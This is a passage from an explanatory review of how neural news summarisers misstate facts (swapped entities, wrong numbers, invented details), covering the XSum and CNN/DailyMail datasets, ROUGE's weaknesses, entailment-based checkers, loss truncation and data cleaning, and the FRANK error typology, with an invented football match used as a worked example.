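# Factual errors in neural news summaries: swapped names, changed numbers, invented details and how they are detected

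## What an unfaithful summary is

Automatic summarisation uses a computer to turn a long text into a short one. Researchers have worked mostly on news articles, with two kinds of program. Extractive programs copy sentences or phrases from the article. Abstractive programs write their own sentences, with words that may not appear in the article. Only the abstractive approach allows paraphrase and generalisation, as *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) points out. Since about 2015, abstractive programs have used neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of articles with summaries.

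The summaries these networks produce are usually fluent, but they can misstate the article. They may name the losing team as the winner, change a score or a date, or include an event that the article never mentions. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) still lists entities, relations, times and quantities among the unsupported details that a summariser may add.

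A small example helps to keep the kinds of error apart. The following match report is invented, and so are its teams and players:

> Northfield beat Easton 3-1 before 12,400 people. Ana Ruiz scored twice. Easton's Marta Lind was sent off.

An extractive program might return the first sentence as it stands. An abstractive one might produce "Ruiz scored two as Northfield won", which is fine. These five are faulty or at least doubtful:

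- (a) Easton beat Northfield 3-1.
- (b) Northfield beat Easton 3-2.
- (c) Marta Lind scored twice as Northfield beat Easton 3-1.
- (d) Northfield beat Easton 3-1 in the cup semi-final.
- (e) League champions Northfield beat Easton 3-1.

Suppose the report is accurate, the match was an ordinary league game, and Northfield really are the league champions, although that fact isn't in the report.

### Faithful and factual

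A summary is faithful if the article supports everything in it. It is factual if everything in it is true, whether or not it appears in the article. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as any span that the article does not support. A faithful summary can still paraphrase the article and include anything a reader could infer from it.

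Maynez and colleagues then divide hallucinations into intrinsic errors, which misuse material from the article, and extrinsic errors, which add material that is not in it.

| Summary | Fault | Kind | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | teams exchanged (entity substitution) | intrinsic | no | no |
| (b) | wrong score (quantity error) | extrinsic by origin, intrinsic if contradiction is the test | no | no |
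| (c) | goals credited to the wrong player (entity substitution) | intrinsic | no | no |
| (d) | invented occasion | extrinsic | no | no |
| (e) | true detail missing from the report | extrinsic | no | yes |

Summary (b) is extrinsic if errors are classified by origin, because the score 3-2 appears nowhere in the report. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) instead defines an intrinsic error as one that contradicts the article, and an extrinsic error as one that the article neither supports nor contradicts. By that definition (b) is intrinsic, because the report describes a 3-1 win. "Quantity error" is the safer label, since it fits either paper's definitions.

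People disagree about (e) because they disagree about what a summary is for. Maynez and colleagues would tolerate it because they hold that background knowledge can improve a summary if what it adds is true, though they acknowledge that the field has no consensus on this. A newspaper that wants its summaries to contain only what its reporter wrote would reject (e) along with the rest.

The terminology has kept shifting since. A survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), still defines extrinsic content as content that nobody can verify against the source document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) instead uses "extrinsic" for output without grounding in a model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that comparing results across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

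Real errors can occur together, as (b) and (c) do in a sentence that See and colleagues print from the output of a simple neural summariser. In the article being summarised, the tennis player Andy Murray had beaten Dominic Thiem 3-6, 6-4, 6-1. The summary named Bedene as the loser, a player the article mentions in connection with an earlier tournament, and gave the first set as 6-3.

### How the words get chosen

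A neural summariser writes one word at a time (strictly one token, which may be only a piece of a word). At each step the network takes in the article and the words written so far, and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole summary is the product of the steps:

P(summary | article) = P(word 1 | article) × P(word 2 | word 1, article) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2, article) × …

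The program then searches for a summary with a high probability. Greedy search picks the most likely word at each step, which can produce a poor sentence. Scoring every possible sentence would take far too long. The usual compromise is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial summaries, extends each by every possible word, and again keeps only the best. See and colleagues kept four partial summaries at a time. *A Neural Attention Model for Abstractive Sentence Summarization* (2015), which describes one of the first neural summarisers, already uses the method.

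Suppose the network gives "Northfield" a probability of 0.5 as the first word and "Easton" 0.4. The best continuation of "Northfield" is "beat", at 0.4, and the best continuation of "Easton" is "lost", at 0.9. Greedy search produces "Northfield beat", with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A beam of two also keeps "Easton" after the first step, so it finds "Easton lost", with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Both openings are true. But if the network had given the 0.9 to "beat" instead of "lost", the beam would have favoured the false opening "Easton beat" by the same margin, because the search has no access to the match report except through the network's probabilities. After "Easton beat", the natural next word is "Northfield", since the sentence needs a loser.

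Large language models also generate text from word-by-word probabilities, but they usually pick each word at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of using beam search.

### Why imitation does not reward truth

The probabilities come from training on reference summaries, the human-written summaries that a dataset pairs with its articles. At each position in the reference, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word the human wrote. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

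That formula does not measure truth. Suppose the reference is "Northfield beat Easton 3-1", and after the first three words the network gives "3-1" a probability of 0.6. The loss at that position is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 is on "comfortably", which would be reasonable, or on "3-2", which would be false. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) make the same criticism in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, writing that this kind of training cannot distinguish making up a fact from picking a slightly different synonym.

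The reference summaries used for training can also cause errors. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) sorted 300 headlines by hand from Gigaword, a dataset that pairs the opening sentence of a news story with its headline. They found that 35% of the headlines needed a fact that the sentence did not contain. For example, one sentence reports that Microsoft is unveiling a new operating system, and the headline adds "Thursday". A network that learns to expect "Thursday" there will put weekdays into other headlines, where they may be wrong. Training does not let the network ignore such examples, because the loss becomes infinite if it gives even one reference a probability of zero.

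Their remedy was to drop the examples with the highest loss partway through training. This made sense in their sample, where headlines that needed outside facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the others. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) tested on other data whether noisy examples have higher loss and found only a marginal gap between them and clean ones. This weakens the case for the remedy more than the diagnosis, since bad references can still teach a network to invent details even if their ordinary loss makes them harder to filter out.

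Networks may also replace an uncommon word with a more common one when their predictions are uncertain. See and colleagues noticed that their simple model often did this. One article reported that the administration of Nigeria's new president was confident it could "thwart" criminals. The model replaced "thwart" with "destabilize", so in its summary the administration was confident it could destabilize the country's economy.

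van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, went looking for this uncertainty. They used 500 summaries of BBC articles in which annotators had marked the unsupported spans, and measured the entropy of the network's predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next words. For a model called BART, entropy averaged 3.12 at the first word of an unsupported span and 2.39 at supported words. These were human-written summaries, however. What the figures establish is that the network is less certain at the points where a journalist brought in outside knowledge. That its own inventions start in the same way is plausible, but it is a further step.

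Developers now often add a training stage that does not rely on imitation. In Stiennon and colleagues' version, people compare two summaries of the same text, and a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer. They then train the summariser to score well with that network. Because the score applies to the whole summary, a false result can lower it more than a clumsy synonym does, but only if the people making the comparisons notice the error.

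### XSum and CNN/DailyMail

Two datasets dominate the research on news summaries. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the two outlets with their published highlights, which average 3.75 sentences. The version that See and colleagues used has 312,084 pairs. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, short for "extreme summarization", which contains 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. Each article's professionally written introductory sentence serves as the summary, and the rest is the text to summarise. The articles average 431 words and the summaries 23.

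XSum requires far more rewriting than CNN/DailyMail. Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the words and 83% of the word pairs in XSum's reference summaries do not occur in the article, compared with about 17% and 54% in both CNN and DailyMail. A summariser can do acceptably on CNN/DailyMail largely by copying, and the best model of See and colleagues copied whole sentences 35% of the time. A model that copies is less likely to invent details, so an error rate measured on one dataset is a poor guide to the rate on the other.

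A summary can use words that are not in the article and still be faithful. One XSum summary says a plane made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal, which any reader can infer because the article's opening sentence says the beach is south-west of Lisbon. Other XSum summaries contain details that no reader could get from the article, which makes them risky examples to imitate. XSum and CNN/DailyMail are both still in use. The tests that *Thomson* (2026) describes for new models include 400 yes-or-no questions on the faithfulness of CNN/DailyMail summaries and 1,250 on XSum summaries.

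### ROUGE, and a perfect score for the wrong winner

For most of this period the standard way to grade a summariser was ROUGE, a family of scores that count the overlap between a summary and the reference. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, checked the scores against human ratings of how much of the reference's content a summary covered. ROUGE-1 counts single words. Its recall is the share of the reference's words that turn up in the summary, its precision is the share of the summary's words that turn up in the reference, and the usual figure, F1, combines the two:

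F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Northfield beat Easton 3-1" and "3-1" counts as one word, summary (a), "Easton beat Northfield 3-1", contains all four of its words and no others. Recall is 4/4, precision is 4/4, and F1 is 1.0, the highest possible score, even though the summary reverses the winner. The faithful summary "Ruiz scored two as Northfield won" shares only "Northfield" with the reference, so its recall is 1/4, its precision is 1/6, and its F1 is 0.20.

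Other ROUGE metrics do take account of word order. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words, but (a) and the faithful summary both score zero on it. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts have in the same order, with gaps allowed. On this metric (a) scores 0.5 and the faithful summary 0.20, so the false summary still scores higher. Lin uses "the gunman kill police" to show that ROUGE-L can catch a reversal that ROUGE-2 misses, but compares it with a sentence in nearly the same words as the reference. When a summary paraphrases freely, its overlap with a reference is a poor guide to whether it is true.

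### Checking a summary against the article

A checker is an automatic system that judges whether a summary is faithful by comparing it with the article. Many checkers rely on entailment: one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment model predicts whether the first text entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The match report contradicts (a) and (b). It also contradicts (c), but recognizing this requires combining the facts that Lind plays for Easton and that Easton scored once, so Lind cannot have scored twice, own goals aside. The report neither entails nor contradicts (d) and (e). Entailment by the article therefore tests only faithfulness and cannot separate the invented semi-final from the true remark about the champions.

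Huang and colleagues note two weaknesses of general-purpose entailment models. The models tend to rely on word overlap, which is high in (a), and the first text in most of their training examples is only one or a few sentences long.

Named-entity recognition, a simpler tool, marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text, and in many versions dates and amounts too. A program can then check whether each name in the summary also occurs in the article. This would catch a player the report never mentions. The check does badly on the five summaries because every name in them is in the report. It would flag only the score in (b), and only if the tool covers numbers.

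Plain accuracy can mislead when grading checkers, because faithful and unfaithful summaries seldom come in equal numbers. Suppose 90 of 100 summaries are faithful. A useless checker that passes everything is right 90% of the time. A second checker that passes 81 of the 90 faithful summaries and flags 6 of the 10 unfaithful ones is right 87% of the time, so it looks worse. Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the success rates on the two groups. The first checker gets (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the same as guessing, and the second gets (90% + 60%) / 2 = 75%.

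The verdicts that checkers have to match come from human annotators, who disagree with one another too. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each call 90 of the 100 summaries faithful, and they give the same verdict on 86. Two people assigning verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Fleiss's kappa extends this to three or more annotators.

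### An early estimate: about 30%

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017) believed their paper, *Faithful to the Original*, was the first to study the faithfulness of abstractive summaries. In one of their examples, the source sentence is about officials postponing the repatriation of Bosnian refugees after the UN refugee agency pulled out of a joint return scheme. In the generated summary, the agency pulled out of Bosnia instead, but the summary still scored 0.57 on ROUGE-1.

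To see how common this was, they ran a standard neural summariser on 100 random test sentences from Gigaword and judged the outputs by hand. They marked 68 as faithful, 27 as fake and 5 as too incomplete to judge. When they also gave the summariser a list of who did what in each sentence, the number of fakes fell to 6.

The paper's abstract gives the 27 as "nearly 30%", and later papers repeated the figure as though it held for abstractive summarisation in general. The figure is rough, since a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 36%. The task was also narrower than summarising an article, because the system cut one sentence of about 30 words down to a headline of about eight. The dataset's preparation had also replaced every digit with a # sign, so scores of 3-1 and 3-2 looked identical and the count could not include an error like (b).

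## The 2020 study of invented content in BBC article summaries

The early estimate of 30% came from 100 headlines. In 2020 Maynez and colleagues at Google published a much more careful count. Their annotators marked every word that the article did not support in 2,500 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. About three quarters of the summaries from neural networks contained such words, as did about three quarters of those written by the BBC's own journalists.

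### How the annotators worked

The study used 500 articles chosen at random from XSum's test set. Each had five summaries: the reference, which is the BBC's introductory sentence, and the outputs of four systems trained on XSum. PtGen, the network of See and colleagues, can copy words from the article. Narayan and colleagues designed TConvS2S for XSum. TranS2S and BertS2S are both Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. TranS2S was trained only on XSum, while BertS2S started from BERT, a network already trained on a large body of general text.

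In the paper's main example, the article reports that the MP Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative Party's vote to choose its candidate for mayor of London. It names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival and mentions that Goldsmith hopes to attract supporters of another party, UKIP. PtGen produced "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", followed by a garbled phrase. No Nigel appears in the article. UKIP's leader at the time was Nigel Farage, so "Nigel" probably followed "UKIP leader" many times in the training data. TranS2S called Khan a former mayor of London, which is an intrinsic error because the article mentions both Khan and the office but doesn't say he had held it. BertS2S wrote that Goldsmith had been chosen to contest the election, which is faithful. The reference contains an extrinsic error because it gives the year of the election, 2016, which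 isn't in the article.

After two pilot rounds of training, three annotators read each summary beside its article, marked the unsupported spans and labelled each one intrinsic or extrinsic. They agreed well on individual words, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.67 and 0.73. In a second round, three annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the system summaries with marked spans were nevertheless true. The researchers left the reference summaries out of this round because they presumed those summaries were true.

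The table gives percentages of the 500 summaries from each source. A summary counts as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

| Summary from | Any hallucination | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Faithful | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 75.3 | 19.9 | 63.3 | 24.7 | 27.3 |
| TConvS2S | 78.5 | 17.7 | 71.5 | 21.5 | 26.9 |
| TranS2S | 79.3 | 19.1 | 68.1 | 20.7 | 25.3 |
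| BertS2S | 73.1 | 16.9 | 64.1 | 26.9 | 34.7 |
| BBC journalists (reference) | 76.9 | 7.4 | 73.1 | 23.1 | not judged |

The standard for the "faithful" column is lenient, since the column includes summaries in which one or two annotators found a fault. All the annotators found fault with only about 1,530 of the 2,000 system summaries, but the second round covered 1,869. Apparently, at least one annotator objected to something in 93% of the 2,000.

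The paper concludes that over 90% of the hallucinations from BertS2S, the best system, were false, but its own figures give a slightly lower share. Hallucinations appeared in 73.1% of BertS2S summaries, and annotators confirmed them as true in 7.8% of all BertS2S summaries, which leaves 89% of the summaries with hallucinations unconfirmed. For the four systems together, the figure is 93%. These percentages are shares of summaries, not of individual additions. A summary with a correct year and a wrong name counts as false, and one doubtful annotator was enough to keep a summary out of the "true" group. The proportion of individual additions that were true may therefore have been higher.

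### The missing first sentence

Journalists' summaries in XSum often contain information that is missing from their articles because each summary is the article's introductory sentence, which XSum removes from the text. The journalist wrote the introduction and the body to be read together, and had no reason to repeat in the body what was already in the introduction.

*Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (Guo, Clavel and colleagues, 2022) includes an XSum article that begins "Archibald, 22, dominated the event". The missing opening sentence identified her as the cyclist Katie Archibald and the event as the omnium at the European Track Championships in Paris. As with the "Thursday" in the Gigaword headline, a network that learns to add such details will often add the wrong ones to a story about another cyclist.

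In this way, true references can teach a network to make false statements. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* reports a clear example from a medical dataset, where some summaries state how current the evidence is, using a date that isn't in the source text. The trained networks learned to include this statement but filled in the wrong dates.

The 2020 study could not prove this explanation, because every system in it had learned from the same references. Two later experiments varied what the network had to imitate. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tested language models that can write a summary from an instruction alone, and had crowd workers rate each summary as faithful or not. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored 0.97 on XSum articles without examples in its prompt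 and 0.77 when the prompt included five XSum articles and their references. Five examples from CNN/DailyMail lowered its score on that dataset only from 0.99 to 0.98. The references scored 0.37 on XSum and 0.84 on CNN/DailyMail.

This is strong evidence because only the examples given to the model had changed. The test isn't quite clean, though, because XSum references also reword the article more freely, which causes errors of its own.

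The second experiment comes from *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained two copies of the same network on Multi-News, in which professional editors summarise groups of articles. One network was given the first 800 words of each group and the other only the first 500, but both learned from the same summaries. The 500-word network's training summaries therefore contained more details that its input didn't support. After adjusting for how much each network copied from the articles, the researchers found that 68.9% of the 800-word network's summaries were faithful, compared with 64.4% of the other's. The difference is small but consistent with the explanation.

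### Errors that the references do not explain

Imitation of the reference summaries explains extrinsic errors much better than intrinsic ones. Only 7.4% of the references contained an intrinsic error, compared with 16.9% to 19.9% of the system summaries. Even the intrinsic errors in the references can be harmless, as when a journalist writes "President Obama" although the article mentions Obama and the presidency without saying that he is president. Calling Khan a former mayor is a factual error, and the network can't have learned it from journalists who knew who the mayor was.

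*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) gives a similar example from a system trained on CNN/DailyMail. The article reports the death of the world's oldest person and says that she was born on March 5, 1898, but the summary says that she died on that date. In the paper's annotations, systems trained on CNN/DailyMail contradicted the article more often than those trained on XSum, which more often invented material. This difference would be expected if systems learn to invent material from XSum's reference summaries and the contradictions have some other source.

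PtGen could copy words from the article but still contradicted it. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, it made the fewest extrinsic errors and the most intrinsic ones, so it was good at copying words and worse at combining them. General training before XSum helped more than the ability to copy. Unsupported spans averaged 6.1 words in BertS2S summaries and 8.5 in PtGen summaries, a difference that doesn't show up in a count of faulty summaries. Repetition and incoherence had almost no correlation with faithfulness.

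The exact rates depend heavily on the method. Durmus and colleagues also tested PtGen and TConvS2S on XSum, and about 40% of the judgements of each were "faithful", whereas Maynez and colleagues found 24.7% and 21.5%. Durmus and colleagues first removed sentences that made no sense, and they averaged annotators' votes on whole sentences instead of having them mark words. They reported 60.5% for BertSum, another network that started from BERT. Dreyer and colleagues got 36.8% for BertSum, even though they put the BBC's missing first sentence back into the article before annotators judged the summaries.

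All these systems are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The 0.97 from the prompted model of 2022 already comes from a different period, and FaithBench, discussed in its own section below, covers more recent models.

### Finding the errors automatically

Maynez and colleagues used the 2,500 annotated summaries to test which automatic scores agreed with people's judgments of faithfulness. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated. ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.197. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words instead of their spelling, had 0.190. A method that generates questions from the summary and tries to answer them from the article had 0.044. The highest correlation, 0.431, came from an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the article entails the summary.

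Even with a correlation of 0.431, the entailment model made many mistakes. The model, which was trained on single sentences, classified 20% of the references as contradicting their articles. That figure seems too high, since journalists wrote the references to introduce their own stories.

The researchers also used the entailment model to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, keeping the one with the highest entailment probability. This gave 31.5% faithful summaries, compared with 26.9% from always using BertS2S, a gain of 23 summaries in 500. ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. After further training of the entailment model on the human annotations, ROUGE-1 rose to 37.3 and the faithful share was almost unchanged at 31.7%.

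They also warned that this kind of score is easy to game. Every article entails its own first sentence, so a program that just returned that sentence would look perfectly faithful. They advised using entailment together with a score such as ROUGE, which checks that the summary resembles a human one.

That safeguard creates a new problem on XSum. *FactPEGASUS* (2022) points out that if the reference contains a hallucination, a system that leaves it out will score lower on ROUGE than one that reproduces it. Data from Zhang and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They ranked systems by ROUGE-L and by human ratings of faithfulness, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, another measure that runs from −1 to 1. It was 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail but −0.27 on XSum, where systems with higher ROUGE scores tended to be slightly less faithful.

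Some researchers have since stopped using the original references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) scores systems against summaries written by large language models, on the grounds that these are better and match human preferences more closely. This avoids the missing-sentence problem, but a system may score higher for resembling the model that wrote the references.

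### Ignoring the worst references

If bad references cause invention, an obvious remedy is to stop learning from them. Loss truncation, the method by which Kang and Hashimoto dropped high-loss examples, has three steps:

1. Train on all the examples for a while. Early losses don't reveal which references are bad, and even a bad reference can teach fluent English.
2. Keep a record of the losses on the last 10,000 examples, and find the cut-off that a chosen fraction c of them exceeds.
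3. Continue training, but set the loss to zero for any example above the cut-off.

The theory behind it asks how easily an ideal judge could tell the network's output from human writing. The measure is a distance that runs from 0, where the judge can only guess, to 1, where the judge is always right. Suppose a network can never produce one tenth of the references but matches the rest perfectly. The ordinary loss is infinite, although the distance is only 0.1. Kang and Hashimoto prove a limit that behaves better:

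distance² ≤ ½ × KL + 2c + c²

KL measures how poorly the network fits the references that remain after truncation. In the example it is zero and c is 0.1, so the distance can be at most √0.21, or about 0.46. But the paper's main experiment used c = 0.6, which makes the right-hand side at least 1.56. Since the distance can never be more than 1, the theorem guarantees nothing in that case. It is informative only when c is below about 0.41. Setting c to 0.6 also discards many good examples, since only 35% of the headlines in the paper's sample needed outside facts.

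The case for the method therefore rests on ratings by crowd workers, who judged how much of the information in a headline came from the article. Headlines from the truncated network averaged 3.79, against 3.51 for an ordinary network with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. Many of the human headlines contained outside facts, which helps explain their lower score. The truncated network also generated many candidates and chose one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss, which made its output much less varied. No ordinary network in the comparison had the same filter, although beam search also favours probable wording, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from truncation itself.

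*On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* tested the method again and counted summaries with a name, number or date that wasn't in the source. Truncation reduced their share only from 76.9% to 72.6% on XSum, but from 68.1% to 58.8% on CNN/DailyMail. Its effect was limited partly because most of a summary's loss comes from ordinary words, which outnumber the names and hide any signal from them. The XSum result may also understate the method's effect, because all the networks in the test started from one already trained on XSum and so had learned from the bad references before truncation began.

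### Removing them beforehand

The alternative is to clean the dataset before training. Guo and colleagues scored every XSum training pair with three automatic checkers and dropped any pair that ranked in the lowest quarter on at least one. This left 118,427 of 204,045 pairs, or 58%. They then trained one small BART on the cleaned set, another on the full set, and a third on a random selection as large as the cleaned set.

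| Training set (XSum) | DAE | BARTScore | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.420 | −2.452 | 21.78 |
| Cleaned | 0.447 | −2.383 | 21.50 |
| Random, same size | 0.413 | −2.386 | 20.27 |

DAE and BARTScore are two of the three checkers, and higher scores are better on both. The cleaned set scores highest on each, but the random selection scores almost as high on BARTScore, so that improvement can't be attributed to the cleaning. Only DAE shows a clear benefit over random removal. However, DAE also helped to choose the training data, which makes it a poor independent check, and the researchers acknowledge that they did no human evaluation.

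The filter, which removed 42% of the pairs, was probably too mild. If 76.9% of XSum's references contain a hallucination, as in the 2020 sample, then about 60% of the remaining pairs would still contain one even if every removed pair did. But a stricter filter would leave far fewer examples.

Other methods remove less text. One, by Tanya Goyal and Greg Durrett, keeps the whole reference but ignores words that a checker marks as unsupported. Guo and colleagues suspect that such gaps could disrupt a network that relies on context. A later section discusses whether filters that look only for unsupported names should remove additions that are true.

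### Copying less, erring more

Making a network copy more will probably make its summaries more faithful, even if it paraphrases no better. In 2020, Durmus and colleagues found that BertSum scored 95.0% for faithfulness when trained on CNN/DailyMail and 60.5% when trained on XSum, whose summaries are more heavily reworded, even after they removed sentences copied straight from the article. Annotators also agreed less on the XSum summaries, which suggests that errors in heavily reworded text are harder for people to spot. But the two datasets also differ in how reliable their references are, so the comparison can't separate the effect of rewording from that of reference quality.

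Dreyer and colleagues found a way to separate them. They took trained BART networks and changed only how much each one copied while it was writing. For every run of L words taken from the article, they multiplied the summary's probability by

2^(−L² / h²)

Copying four words in a row halves the probability when h = 4 and divides it by 16 when h = 2. Inverting the factor rewards copying instead. The researchers measured abstractiveness on a scale from 0% for pure copying to 100% for no overlap with the article, and collected human judgements on 600 summaries for each setting.

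| Setting | CNN/DailyMail: abstractiveness | CNN/DailyMail: faithful | XSum: abstractiveness | XSum: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reward for copying | – | – | 55.8% | 53.7% |
| Reward for copying | 9.7% | 94.8% | 74.5% | 51.7% |
| No change | 17.6% | 91.2% | 80.8% | 45.3% |
| Mild penalty (h = 4) | 43.5% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 43.7% |
| Strong penalty (h = 2) | 70.8% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 40.7% |

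Faithfulness falls steadily in both columns as the networks copy less, but it also differs between the columns. At an abstractiveness of a little over 70%, the network trained on CNN/DailyMail was faithful 76.7% of the time and the one trained on XSum 51.7%. Rewording can't explain a 25-point difference between networks that reword about equally. XSum's reference summaries are the most likely cause. ROUGE scores would not have revealed most of this. On CNN/DailyMail, the mild penalty lowered faithfulness by about four points while ROUGE-L rose slightly, from 41.0 to 41.5.

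The same reasoning applies to loss truncation. Copying alone can make a network more faithful, as Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) showed in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They divided the Gigaword headlines into four groups by how many of their words came from the article, and trained a network on each group. Faithfulness rose with the amount of copying, from 71.8% for the lowest group to 89.2% for the highest.

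Loss truncation raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of copied words from 76.1% to 79.6%. Interpolating between the two nearest of the four networks gives a faithfulness of about 87.8% at that level of copying. With only 200 articles, this difference means little. Truncation was clearly better than ordinary training, but no better than choosing references that stay close to the article. The Goyal and Durrett method did not beat the four networks on Gigaword either, although it did on a set of how-to articles.

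Ladhak and colleagues also showed that the trade-off between faithfulness and copying can be eased. When human judges picked the faithful headline with the least copying from the four networks' outputs, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful and 64% of their words were copied. When an automatic checker made the choice instead, 84.2% were faithful and 65% of the words were copied, which is about as faithful as ordinary training with considerably less copying.

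Large language models changed the situation because they can summarise without imitating XSum. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that people strongly preferred GPT-3's prompted summaries to those of networks trained on the standard datasets, and that GPT-3's summaries avoided the factual errors typical of those datasets. There is still a trade-off between original wording and faithfulness. *BLooP* (2026) describes a way to make language models copy more as they write, which improves faithfulness but makes the wording less original. With this method, Llama's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles contained half as many of the reference summaries' new words as before.

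In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) found that asking a model to reason first does not reliably prevent errors. They tested eight ways of prompting for reasoning, along with three models that reason by default, on eight datasets. Explicit reasoning often brought summaries closer to the references but could make them less faithful to the source. The models with built-in reasoning tended to produce summaries that were more faithful but further from the references. Letting those models reason for longer did not reliably help and sometimes made the summaries less consistent with the source.

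## FRANK: sorting summary errors into types

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) sorts errors mainly by which part of the statement is wrong. Maynez and colleagues had sorted them by where the wrong material came from, which separates a misused name from an invented one but puts a reversed result, a misleading pronoun and a false explanation in the same class. The FRANK dataset contains 2,250 machine-written news summaries. Three people judged every sentence, and they found errors in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones. The paper uses the word "factual", but the annotators compared each summary only with its article, so the figures measure faithfulness.

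### The seven types

The examples below all misreport the same fictional match. Northfield beat Easton 3-1 before 12,400 people, Ana Ruiz scored twice, and Easton's Marta Lind was sent off.

| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate error | the event or relation itself | Northfield drew with Easton. |
| Entity error | who or what took part, or an attribute of theirs | Easton beat Northfield 3-1. |
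| Circumstance error | the time, place, manner or a similar detail | Northfield beat Easton behind closed doors. |
| Coreference error | a pronoun or other reference points to the wrong person, or to nobody | Ana Ruiz scored twice. She was sent off. |
| Discourse link error | the connection between two statements | Ruiz scored twice because Lind was sent off. |
| Out-of-article error | the article does not contain the information | Ruiz will leave Northfield this summer. |
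| Grammatical error | the sentence is too garbled to check | Northfield the beat sent Easton were. |

The first three types come from frame semantics, a linguistic theory that describes an event as a frame made up of a predicate, usually a verb, and its elements. Core elements are essential to the event, as a winner and a loser are to a victory. Other elements, such as the time and place, add optional detail. A wrong predicate is a predicate error, a wrong core element is an entity error, and a wrong detail is a circumstance error. Swapping two participants is also an entity error.

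Of the five faulty match summaries, (a), which reverses the teams, and (c), which gives Ruiz's goals to Lind, clearly contain entity errors. The invented cup semi-final in (d) could be a circumstance error, because the occasion is a detail of the win, or an out-of-article error, because the report mentions no cup. Summary (e) calls Northfield the league champions, which is true but not in the report, so this is an out-of-article error. FRANK has no separate type for true additions.

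### Where the numbers go

Wrong numbers have no error type of their own in FRANK either. Dates are the simplest case. In one of the paper's examples, a summary gives 2014 instead of 2019 as the year US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine. FRANK classifies this as a circumstance error because it concerns when the event happened.

The wrong score in summary (b), 3-2 instead of 3-1, is harder to classify. It describes how Northfield won, which suggests a circumstance error. An annotator who treats the number of goals each team scored as an attribute of that team might call it an entity error. Another might notice that 3-2 appears nowhere in the report and choose out-of-article. The definitions allow all three readings. FRANK's annotators often disagreed in this way, with one choosing out-of-article where the other two had chosen circumstance.

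Later users of the scheme face the same problem. *InFi-Check* (2026), which reuses FRANK's type names, illustrates circumstance errors with a sentence about how many students and teachers died in a shooting. The victims are participants in that event, so "entity error" would describe the error at least as well.

FRANK's number errors are scattered among several types, so its published categories can't be used to measure how often summarisers get numbers wrong. This matters because wrong numbers are common, at least among journalists. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorts 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023, and 79 of them, about a third, corrected a number. Summarisers may make different mistakes.

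### What the annotators found

Pagnoni and colleagues took 250 articles from each dataset. For XSum, they reused outputs from the four systems Maynez and colleagues had studied. For CNN/DailyMail, they used five systems, with BART among the newest. All nine predate the large language models that now write most machine summaries, so the error rates apply to systems from about 2015 to 2020.

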